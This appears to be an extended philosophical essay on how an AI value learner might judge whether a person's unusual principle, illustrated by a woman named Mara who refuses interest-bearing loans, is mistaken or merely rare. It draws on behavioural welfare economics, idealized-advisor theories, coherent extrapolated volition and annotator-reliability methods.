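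The online results are more worrying, because people who had adopted the absurd rule changed their gambles to fit it as often as people who had adopted the sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier, less attentive choices. They also found that people with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were twice as likely to conform to independence as to drop it, while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Some apparent corrections may therefore be deference to whatever rule is on the screen.

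Tiredness also affects whether people resolve conflicts. In a laboratory version that charged people $1 to make their own choice instead of adopting a rule, they left 33 per cent of the first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of the last. If Mara changes nothing, she may just be tired of the questions.

These figures give a rough idea of how much the learner could infer from Mara's answer. Suppose people drop a mistaken rule as often as the laboratory participants dropped the absurd ones, 35 per cent of the time, and a sound rule as often as they dropped the standard ones, 13 per cent of the time. If Mara drops her rule, the odds that it was mistaken rise by a factor of 35/13 ≈ 2.7. If she keeps it, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of only 87/65 ≈ 1.3. With the online figures of 22 and 24 per cent, the learner could infer little from either answer. A rule about gambles that someone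 adopted half an hour ago is also a poor proxy for one she has lived by for decades.

### Discarding choices made in error

A learner might instead decide which of Mara's choices should count. This is one aim of *behavioural welfare economics*, which tries to work out what makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose that option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. If she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, their rule does not rank them.

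The result can still be informative. In an example from Bernheim, someone will accept various prices between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked. An economist can conclude that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her, without deciding which answer was her real one.

Bernheim and Rangel narrow such ranges by discarding choices that a person makes while misunderstanding her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right and don't want to be run over, so nobody should infer that they like danger. The evidence of misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew or her statement that she had misread something.

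They don't think that asking people to choose between their own choices can settle a conflict. The verdict is another choice, and a critic could ask whether the person endorses that one too, and so on without end. This is also a reason not to treat Mara's answer on reconsideration as final. It deserves extra weight only if she understood more when she gave it, as Nielsen and Rehbeck assume their participants did.

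Bernheim also distinguishes judgments about what we want for its own sake from judgments about how to get it. Norma, who prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, picks a yellow box because she remembers it as holding bananas. It holds pears, and the red box she turned down holds apples. Her only mistake was about how to get the fruit she wanted. Bernheim argues that behavioural research has discredited some judgments of this kind, but none about what we want for its own sake. On this view, if Mara knows she would repay £3,400 and understands what signing would be like for her, nobody else is in a position to overrule her refusal.

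The proposal runs into difficulty when Mara refuses a loan at interest but accepts a fee-based loan at the same price. An economist has to decide whether these are different loans or the same loan described in two ways. If they are different, her choices don't conflict. If they are the same, she has both accepted and refused the loan, and neither accepting nor refusing is better for her unless the economist can discard one of the choices. Someone who objects to interest would say the loans are different, while someone who panics at the word might agree, when calm, that they are the same. Bernheim recommends relying partly on what people say they care about, so here too the economist would have to ask Mara. Her answer would determine whether her choices conflict.

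### The rational agent inside

Other economists hope to recover a complete and consistent set of preferences that a person's errors hide. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who favour policies that steer people towards better choices, want to make people better off by their own judgment. They take that judgment to be what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no such set of preferences to recover.

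They imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but knows everything relevant, never reasons badly and has perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. These facts may still not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he can follow his inclination without breaking any principle of reasoning, and like Joe, he is inclined to take whatever is at the front.

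So even if economists could remove all of Joe's errors, they might not find a settled preference for cake or fruit. Infante and colleagues say that economists who expect to find one are picturing a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. No psychological theory explains how this inner agent would form its preferences.

They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Households often fail to choose the cheapest supplier of identical energy, and it seems safe to assume they would rather pay less. Mara's refusal would be a mistake of this kind if money were all she cared about. If she also cares about not paying interest, she has to weigh that against £1,600, and her choice is more like Joe's.

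The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can identify some of Joe's real preferences without an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and regrets eating cake, we can reasonably say that he would rather have fruit. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. When he is hungry in the cafeteria, he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy the cake. Asking him which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it.

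Mara's learner faces the same problem. Mara might give up her rule if the learner raised the subject in January with the gas bill on the table, but reaffirm it if asked at a family gathering where people were telling stories about her grandmother. Neither setting involves a false belief or a failure of logic. The learner could ask in both and treat a consistent answer as better evidence, but if her answers differed, it would have no neutral setting in which to decide between them.

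A different defence assumes no hidden psychology. It defines a person's corrected preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent. But several consistent sets of preferences may be equally close to her current ones. Savage could have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and the definition alone doesn't explain why he should have switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 instead.

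The objection is much weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, because their method can leave a conflict unresolved. Thoma argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) that their framework withstands it. Bernheim now regards "true preferences" as a fiction. He thinks people put together an overall judgment only when they need one, and may weigh things differently each time. Sugden still maintains that most of the field relies on the idea of an inner rational agent, and would instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) disputes Sugden's criticisms and points to limitations of his alternative.

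Infante and colleagues seem right that nobody should assume there is a consistent inner Mara. But their argument doesn't affect the narrower claim that some of her choices may rest on misunderstandings. A learner can identify those misunderstandings without knowing what she would want in every setting.

### Consistent eccentrics and inconsistent neighbours

A person with settled, consistent preferences can still be wrong. Suppose Mara responds to the news about her savings by moving them to an account that pays no interest. She already avoids mortgages and store cards, and she lends to her sister without interest. The learner has no further conflict to show her, so her unusual principle passes the test.

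Her neighbour Colin believes, as most people do, that he shouldn't pay more for something than he has to. Yet he keeps £2,000 in a savings account at 2 per cent while owing £2,000 on a credit card at 20 per cent. Over a year he earns £40 in interest and pays £400, losing £360 for no reason he can give. Colin fails the test, but his principle is sound. When he sees the figures he will probably pay off the card, so the test will have helped him. But a learner that treated inconsistency as a sign of a bad principle would question his principle and not Mara's.

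The perfectly coherent Caligula would pass as easily as Mara, since he has no kind impulses to conflict with his aim of making people suffer.

Becoming more consistent can even make someone act worse. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck accepts the rule of his time and place that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft, but he helps Jim escape anyway and feels guilty about the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants most often resolved their own conflicts by keeping the rule and changing the choice. If Huck had done the same, he would have turned Jim in. His inconsistency was the best evidence that the rule was mistaken.

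The test is most useful for finding principles that a person misapplies. Mara, for example, would be misapplying her concern for the poor if it led her to refuse the credit union's loan. The test can't show whether the aim behind a principle is right.

### Defending views one never stated

A learner that asks Mara to reconsider also assumes that she knows which views she started with. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested this assumption in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper questionnaire. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

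The researchers asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

Some of these people may have had no firm opinion, and others may have been too polite to object. But Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues found in 2018 that the effect can last. They secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues, and the participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When the participants rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among participants the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered answers.

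Mara would surely notice the mistake if she read on a screen that she approved of borrowing at interest. She might be less certain why she disapproves of it, and the learner needs to know her reasons to tell a conviction from a habit or a panic. If she read that she refuses loans because lenders exploit the poor, she might agree, explain the point well and believe it from then on, even if her real reason had been her grandmother's house. The learner should therefore ask for her reasons in her own words before it suggests any, and record her answer.

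## What a person would want if fully informed

When the learner asks Mara to reconsider, she may be tired or eager to please, and she knows only some of the relevant facts. Many philosophers have instead judged what is good for a person by what a version of her who knew more and reasoned better would want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one that people fully acquainted with both prefer. Henry Sidgwick later described the desirable as what a person would desire if she could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what getting it would be like.

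*On the limits of idealized values* states the general form. Something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would want or endorse it after going through some idealizing procedure. Applied to principles, this gives a test:

P is mistaken for A if A⁺ would not want A to live by P

where A is the actual person and A⁺ is the same person after the procedure. The procedure might give her all the relevant information, let her imagine the facts vividly, remove her biases, or have representatives of different outlooks argue and vote. These can give opposite verdicts on one principle, so the choice of procedure matters a great deal.

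### Four ways to improve Mara

Richard Brandt proposed a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the facts relevant to a desire, while nobody praises, blames or lectures her. He called a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment. Mara might go over the repayment schedule every evening for a month, along with the histories of neighbours who borrowed and came to no harm. Her fear of debt could well wear off, as phobias often do. But Brandt accepted that some desires from early childhood may be too ingrained to change, and by his definition those count as rational. Mara's fear might be one of them if she learned it from her grandmother as a young child.

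Other philosophers use the improved person as an adviser, because what she wants for herself can be irrelevant to the actual person. In *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times, so she doesn't want to look them up. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water.

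David Lewis held that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible, which requires less knowledge than being fully informed. For Michael Smith, what Mara has reason to do is what her fully rational self would want her to do. His account also requires fully rational people to agree, and he held that they would all want the same thing for someone in her circumstances.

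| | The improved Mara | Her rule is mistaken if |
|---|---|---|
| **Brandt** | has faced the facts vividly and often | her aversion to interest has faded |
| **Railton** | knows everything about the actual Mara and makes no errors of reasoning | she would not want the actual Mara to want to refuse |
| **Lewis** | has accurately imagined life with the loan and without it | she would not want to want to refuse |
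| **Smith** | is fully rational | every fully rational person would want someone in Mara's position to sign |

Suppose that Mara refuses out of panic and that nothing would cure it. Her rule passes Brandt's test but probably fails Lewis's, since few people who suffer from a panic want to keep it. Railton's adviser knows that Mara would lie awake for five years if she signed, and might decide that £1,600 is not worth that. She would then want Mara to go on refusing, although she doesn't share the fear and thinks it groundless. A learner built on Railton's test would be right to leave the boiler alone, but it would not have found a conviction behind Mara's refusal.

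Mara's case is more complicated if she refuses on grounds of conscience. Sobel notes that accounts of a person's good have traditionally left out some of her wants, even fully informed ones, to allow for people who knowingly sacrifice their own good. So following a principle can be bad for Mara without the principle being a mistake. To judge a matter of conscience, the learner needs an account of what she has reason to do, as well as of what would make her better off.

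### Why correct desires at all

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies these improvements. Sobel, who disagrees with him, sets out the argument as follows. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no defect. Subjectivists about well-being think that a person's wants make things good for her, so they need a reason to prefer the wants she would have after an improvement to those she has now. They can't reply that the improved wants give more sensible answers, because that suggests they already know which answers are sensible and have adjusted the procedure to produce them.

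If the designers of a value learner keep revising their idealization until the ideal Mara signs for the boiler, her decision reflects the designers' views rather than her own.

Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. Someone who wanted to know which flavour you like best would have you rinse your mouth between samples and would vary the order. They could do this without knowing, or caring, which flavour you would prefer. The precautions make sure that you respond to what each flavour is like. In the same way, a want based on false beliefs about something is, in a sense, not a want for that thing. Sobel adds that anyone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose full information, since nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want.

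Enoch also argued that subjectivists are supposed to connect a person's good to who she actually is, and that only her actual desires do this. Sobel's answer seems right: nobody feels alienated by discovering that she likes butter pecan ice cream, and visitors ask local people about restaurants without feeling that the advice threatens their identity. Enoch allowed an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary notion of value instead of describing it, and many of the best-known subjectivists do propose such a revision.

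However, Sobel's defence justifies showing Mara what five years of repayments would be like, but not taking away her fear, making her more consistent or giving her more sympathy for borrowers, because none of those corrects her picture of the loan. It also doesn't help much with a conviction that interest is wrong, because she could know exactly how it feels to repay £3,400 without learning anything about whether the lender should have charged it.

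### Whether one mind could grasp all the lives

Even if full information is the right standard, perhaps nobody could have it. Sobel argued in 1994 that some experiences exclude others. Someone who has had many first kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone. Mara's case may be similar. After ten years of comfortable borrowing, she would know what debt is like, but she might have lost her sense of what it means never to have owed anyone anything.

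Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes one sort of person, and appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness takes another. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character left with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubted that the adviser would have any authority. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt person hurts her friends, but if the blunt person has none, it's unclear why she should care what the adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

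Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motivations also include her ideals. Mara may be frightened of debt and also wish that money frightened her less. An adviser without that fear would then be closer to Mara's own ideal, and so not a stranger to her. This answer depends on Mara having that ideal, and the learner can ask her whether she does.

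Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options, not to knowing everything one is capable of knowing. The weaker standard is enough for the boiler, since Mara doesn't need to have lived every possible life to judge a five-year loan. But she might need something closer to that to judge whether to remain the kind of person who would never take one.

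Sobel considered having the ideal person live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and Williamson summarize the problems he saw. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the whole process might drive her mad. Having known perfection, she might also decide that her ordinary self was better off dead. There is also more than one ideal Mara. A fully informed Mara of 35 and a fully informed Mara of 70 may give conflicting advice, and choosing between them seems arbitrary.

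Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that a machine simulate versions of Mara that had developed from different starting points along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. No version would need to forget anything. But no member could compare her life with all the others, and if most of the possible paths led to insanity, most members would be insane. One reader also asked why a vote should settle disagreements within a person when few people accept a vote as final in disagreements between people.

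The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, questions whether experience makes someone the best judge. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want anyone to count that as a reason to give him some. He would instead judge his possible futures by his present values. This avoids the heroin, but it also makes the result depend heavily on whatever Mara values now, which may include the rule in question.

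David Velleman (1988) raised a difficulty for Brandt that would remain even if one mind could take in all the facts. The same facts can be presented in figures, words or pictures, and in any order, and people respond differently depending on the presentation. Requiring a vivid presentation doesn't single out one version. The interest on Mara's loan can be described as £400, as £1.54 a week, or as money that a credit union run by her neighbours will spend on its other members. A fourth description could begin with her grandmother's house. The ideal Mara might sign after hearing one of these and refuse after hearing another, though all of them are true.

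### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Suppose we overcome all these difficulties and the ideal Mara still refuses. Her rule could still be a mistake only if a fully informed and consistent person can be wrong about what to want. The standard test case is Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays.

He knows all the relevant facts. He knows that pain on a Tuesday hurts as much as any other pain and that he will be the one to feel it. When he plans, though, he works out the cost of an operation as follows:

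cost = pain × weight of the day

He gives pain a weight of 0 if it falls on a future Tuesday and 1 if it falls on any other day. An operation with 10 units of pain on Tuesday counts as 0 for him, and one with 1 unit on Wednesday counts as 1, so he books the Tuesday operation. His preferences are consistent at the time he books, so the gambles that economists use to expose inconsistency would reveal none.

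Parfit still thought the man irrational for choosing the much worse of two pains just because it would come on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

Sharon Street defended him by asking what his life would actually be like. If his preferences change at midnight, he would be wise to pay the surgeon on Monday and throw away the phone number, because he knows he will try to cancel on Tuesday. The conflict between his earlier and later selves is enough to explain what has gone wrong. If his preferences don't change, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday, feeling the sensation but not minding it. It is hard to see how he has harmed himself, since a pain he doesn't mind is hardly agony. Either way, Street can explain whatever we find wrong with him without appealing to a standard outside him.

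*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that the case can be understood in yet another way. A harder version does seem possible. In it, the man screams on Tuesday like anybody else and would stop the pain if he could, yet even while screaming he judges that he was right to schedule it. His judgments about planning never change, and Parfit would say they are always mistaken. Street would have to say that a man so unlike us makes no mistake, and that we find him absurd because we keep imagining someone more like ourselves.

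As a Humean constructivist, she accepts this about *ideally coherent eccentrics* in general, meaning people whose strange values survive every correction of fact and logic. That is hard to accept, because they include the coherent Caligula. Parfit's side has a difficulty too. If the day of the week can't be a reason, his defenders have to say what can be, and many ordinary concerns look arbitrary from a detached enough point of view, such as most parents' greater concern for their own children than for the children next door.

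If coherence is enough, the learner needs only to find that Mara's rule would survive full information and careful thought to conclude that it is unusual and not mistaken. Otherwise, the learner also needs a list of what counts as a reason, which no amount of information about Mara will provide. Smith's position falls uneasily between these two. He would call the Tuesday man mistaken if all fully rational people would come to agree against him, but nobody has observed whether they would.

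Even so, Mara is in a better position than the Tuesday man. He can give no reason for his indifference to what happens on Tuesdays, while she can appeal to exploitation, her faith, or what it does to neighbours when one profits from another's need. A philosopher who sides with Parfit may reject her reasons after weighing them, but can't dismiss them outright like the day of the week. Full information may also rid most real eccentrics of their odd attitudes before the question comes up. A real person who vividly imagined next Tuesday's operation would probably start to mind it, whereas Parfit simply stipulates that his imaginary man does not.

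### What coherent extrapolated volition asks a machine to compute

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using idealization to set the goal of a machine far more intelligent than people. The machine would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. He described the proposal as a work in progress that he might scrap within a year.

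Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is for box B. To find it, a machine would need an accurate model of how Fred decides. In his later comment, Yudkowsky says the machine would then separate what Fred ultimately values from what he believes about the world, replace his beliefs with its own better ones, and run the model again. Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate values from beliefs, so the proposal needs normative assumptions before it can begin. Yudkowsky acknowledges that any accurate model of a person would be a mess and that getting coherent advice out of it isn't trivial.

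Besides correcting a person's beliefs, the machine has to consider which of their motives they wish to change. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. The machine looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Mara might likewise say that she refuses loans because lenders exploit people, when in fact she is afraid. The machine would extrapolate a calmer Mara if she wishes to be less afraid, but it would leave the fear in if she values it as a kind of prudence.

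Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust the result.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Mara would keep her rule in 70 per cent of the ways her reflection might go and drop it in the other 30, her volition is spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. She is muddled if she would regret signing and would equally regret refusing.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual Mara. It is short if she would agree as soon as she saw the repayment schedule, medium if she would need years of education and argument, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible.

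When there is too much spread and muddle, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, adds that nobody should try this with the first advanced machine they build.

Someone still has to choose how to calculate what a person would want. Yudkowsky jokes that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, read Fred's wishes from the waving of its leaves, and still call the procedure an extrapolation of his volition. He proposes letting the extrapolated people revise the procedure. But some initial procedure has to produce those people, and he admits that different starting points may lead to different results, each approved by the extrapolated people who reach it.

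### What happens to a lone dissenter

After extrapolating each person's wishes, the machine has to combine them, and unusual principles are most at risk at this step. Agreement, as Yudkowsky defines it, increases with the number of people who share a wish and with how strongly and clearly they hold it. He says a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent.

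He gives no formula, but if each side's weight is its number of people multiplied by the average strength of their wish, the 10 per cent must care more than six times as strongly as the 60 per cent to outweigh them. By the same formula, a single dissenter in a world of eight billion would have to care 800 million times as strongly as the average member of a 10 per cent group to balance it, and nobody cares that much about interest.

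The proposal protects Mara in two ways. It requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so a minority can block a change more easily than it can make one. It also has the machine leave people alone where they don't agree. LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the machine should act only on the coherent parts of what people would want and otherwise keep options open. In Arbital's example, almost everyone would want the machine to save them from destruction, but they would not agree on pizza toppings, so it should save them and stay out of their choice of toppings. Mara's rule about her own borrowing seems closer to a choice of toppings, so she would keep it unless the rest of humanity, fully informed, came to want it gone.

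They might, and Yudkowsky discusses this danger as a tyranny of the extrapolated majority. He considers giving each person her own extrapolated wishes instead. His main objection is that individuals who each had their own procedure could never change the arrangement as a whole, whereas a collective procedure could later decide to hand everything over to individuals. He also worries about infants, whose present minds may contain no wish to grow up. If he turned out to belong to a libertarian 5 per cent and had thrown away the chance to free everyone, he would accept that as better than being dead.

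The calculation gives little weight to present opinion, which helps dissenters who are ahead of their time. The Germantown petitioners of 1688 had few supporters, but the machine would have worked out what slaveholders would want if they knew more and had grown up further, and it would have counted the enslaved people, whose wishes on the subject were strong and hardly muddled. But Yudkowsky points out that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that something about a good future would horrify us. So if the machine predicted that everyone, including Mara, would eventually despise her rule, her horror would be no evidence either way about whether the machine had made an error.

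Giving weight to strong feelings can also reward the wrong people. Arbital says that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since hardly anyone would care much about continuing it. But a note added in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a trap in one way of setting up the negotiation, in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, failed talks are worth

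0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore surrender the whole future to the 1 per cent in return for being left out of hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out that starting point. A procedure that protects Mara because she cares intensely needs some other ground for refusing the people who intensely want to hurt her.

### Values with a suspicious origin

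Mara's idealized self will presumably hear arguments as well as facts, and some arguments threaten many values at once. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, propose one family of these arguments as a test for any method of choosing a machine's values. An *evolutionary debunking argument* starts from the premises that natural selection shaped a certain value and that natural selection doesn't track moral truth, and concludes that we have no justification for the value. We would be like someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and discovers that she once swallowed a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief might still be true, but she has lost her grounds for it.

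Such an argument could be made against Mara's conviction. Perhaps people resent moneylenders because resentment once protected small groups from members who took more than they gave. That would explain her conviction whether or not interest is wrong. But the lender's sense that people should keep their bargains may have a similar history, and an argument that discredits both views doesn't settle the dispute.

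Dale and Saad argue that the evolutionary origins of our values might matter even to subjectivists, who don't think that values track anything. On one subjectivist view, moral truth is whatever would survive a person's fully informed reflection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief on learning how it evolved. On this view, her belief is false. Facts about evolution are relevant to her values because she would treat them as relevant. The same belief would remain true for another person if he would keep it after learning its history.

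Philosophers disagree sharply about which of these arguments work, so a designer can't just program in the correct response. Dale and Saad also warn that a machine could overreact. It might learn to give up prejudice against other species because the prejudice has tribal origins, then give up the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might also stay sound after any one argument but go astray after a series of them. Dale and Saad recommend that machines err towards changing too little, because a wrong response to such an argument could make a safe machine dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous machine safe. The same caution suits a learner that simulates Mara. If she keeps her rule after learning the facts and gives it up only after hearing a clever account of its origins, the change is better evidence of how persuasive the argument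 is than of what she values.

### What to estimate and what to choose

Part of working out what Mara would want if fully informed is ordinary prediction. The learner can estimate which of her beliefs are false, how people like her have reacted to a repayment schedule, and how long a fear of debt usually lasts once someone has borrowed safely. It can also ask her whether she wants to be rid of the fear. But no data can establish how much information is enough, which accurate presentation of it is fair, whether her preferences at 35 or at 70 should count, or whether someone with unusual but coherent principles can be wrong. Somebody has to decide these things, and the decision may determine whether the learner judges her principle mistaken or just unusual.

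The learner can at least test whether its choices about how to idealize Mara affect the result. Suppose it simulates twelve idealizations, combining three ways of presenting the facts, two ages, and Mara's fear either as it is or much reduced. If she keeps her rule in all twelve, those choices don't affect the result. If she keeps it in the six where the fear remains and drops it in the other six, the result depends on whether the fear is a defect, and Mara's own view of her fear is the best available guide. If her answer changes with how the learner presents the facts, the learner should not report any answer as what she would really want.

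The simulations could also be wrong, and for the most part nobody could tell. If the learner predicts that Mara would sign after reading the schedule, she can test the prediction by reading it. But nobody can test a prediction about a Mara who has lived every life and heard every argument. So the learner has a reason to trust short extrapolations over long ones, even if the ideal Mara, supposing there is one, would be the better judge.

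## How comparison with other people turns a minority view into an error

A learner seldom has much evidence about any one person. Lenders might offer Mara a loan only once every few years, so a learner would never see her refuse a hundred. Designers therefore let the learner start from what other people want and adjust that guess as evidence about Mara comes in. The starting guess is usually close because most people are fairly typical, but it is least accurate for people with rare values.

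### Starting from everyone else

Suppose that 2 per cent of people object to interest and refuse loans 95 per cent of the time. The other 98 per cent refuse a good loan only by accident, 5 per cent of the time. After one refusal, the chance that Mara has a real objection is

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

The learner should still assume at first that an accident is more likely. But accidents rarely repeat, and by the third refusal the chance of a real objection is 99 per cent. If slips were the only kind of mistake, the learner would misunderstand Mara's rare value only two or three times.

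Now suppose that 5 per cent of the people who don't object to interest have a fixed error, such as panic or a belief that debts double, and also refuse 95 per cent of the time. They make up 4.9 per cent of the whole population.

| Refusals by Mara | Chance of a real objection if other people only slip | Chance if some have a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 17% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 99% | 29% |
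| 100 | almost 100% | 29% |

The learner can soon rule out an accident from Mara's refusals, but not a fixed error. The chance that she is an objector therefore never rises above 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.049) ≈ 0.29, the objectors' share of the people who refuse consistently. However often she refuses, the learner's estimate still depends on how common her view is.

The learner's conclusion also depends on which people it compares Mara with. If it started from the 32 per cent who gave religious reasons in the Jordanian survey, and again assumed that 5 per cent of the rest had a fixed error, the ceiling would be about 90 per cent. Even if Mara behaved identically in both countries, the learner would probably respect her refusals in one and correct them in the other.

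Other people can be more useful as a source of tests. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who object to interest would accept a fee-based loan at the same price, but only 20 per cent of people with a fixed error would. If Mara accepts one, the chance that she objects to interest rises from 29 to 65 per cent. But to get the 90 and 20 per cent figures, somebody must already have sorted other people into objectors and people in error.

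### Scoring people against one another

Statisticians have a method for telling good judgments from bad ones when nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced it for patients' records, which contain measurement errors. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to annotators, the people who label the examples a system learns from.

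The method assumes that each item has one true label, and that each annotator has a fixed tendency to mistake one label for another. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes how it alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. One step estimates the true labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. The other estimates how reliable each annotator is by comparing their answers with the estimated labels.

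Suppose Mara, her neighbour Colin and three other people label ten loans as acceptable or unacceptable. Six are ordinary loans at interest, two are fair loans with a fee, and two are swindles. The three other people reject only the swindles. Colin, who is watching television, also rejects two of the ordinary loans by mistake. Mara accepts only the two loans with a fee.

If the method starts from a majority vote, it treats eight loans as acceptable and two as unacceptable. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual way to score an annotator from this result, which is to average their accuracy on each kind of item.

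| Annotator | Acceptable loans accepted | Unacceptable loans rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three others | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Colin | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.875 |
| Mara | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.625 |

Tossing a coin would score 0.5 on average. Mara applied her rule every time, but the method estimates that she is less reliable than Colin, who wasn't paying attention. Her rejection of a loan now multiplies the odds that it is unacceptable by only 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3, and the next round of estimates gives the same result. A thousand loans in the same proportions would give her the same score, with less uncertainty.

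The labels could also mean that Mara is right about all ten loans and the three others each wrongly accept the same six. The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and three people are very unlikely to make the same six mistakes by chance. Under that assumption, the explanation that the majority is right fits the labels thousands of times better, so the method gives the alternative almost no weight. But the three others may have grown up with the same banks and the same advertisements, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than the method assumes.

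The method works well when there is a right answer and people err independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial. With five labels per item, a majority vote recovered 87 per cent of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94 per cent. A learner would be right to use the method to find out whether Mara's lender charges 5 per cent.

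Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested the method on two collections of safety ratings, in which more than a hundred people had judged items safe or unsafe. In the collection where almost everyone had rated almost everything, the method assigned one label a probability above 99 per cent for 98 per cent of the items, although the raters had often disagreed. "Safe" was the less common verdict, and for items the method labelled safe, it estimated that raters recognized them as safe only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Kohli concludes that the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. He admits that his comparison can't prove this, because it measures the method against the raters' actual spread of opinion, and someone who believes each item has a single true label would say that the spread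 is what needed correcting.

Such scores can also be used to decide whose answers to keep. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters for spammers, people who click through a task for the money. They used safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them known spammers, and a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them known spammers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the rest. Once a filter had removed more than about 5 per cent of the annotators, the average answers drifted away from those of the genuine annotators.

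The filters failed partly because their designers expected spammers to answer at random. Most of the real spammers were indistinguishable from other people, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. A better filter would flag repeated answers, but it might also flag Mara, who gives the same answer about every loan at interest.

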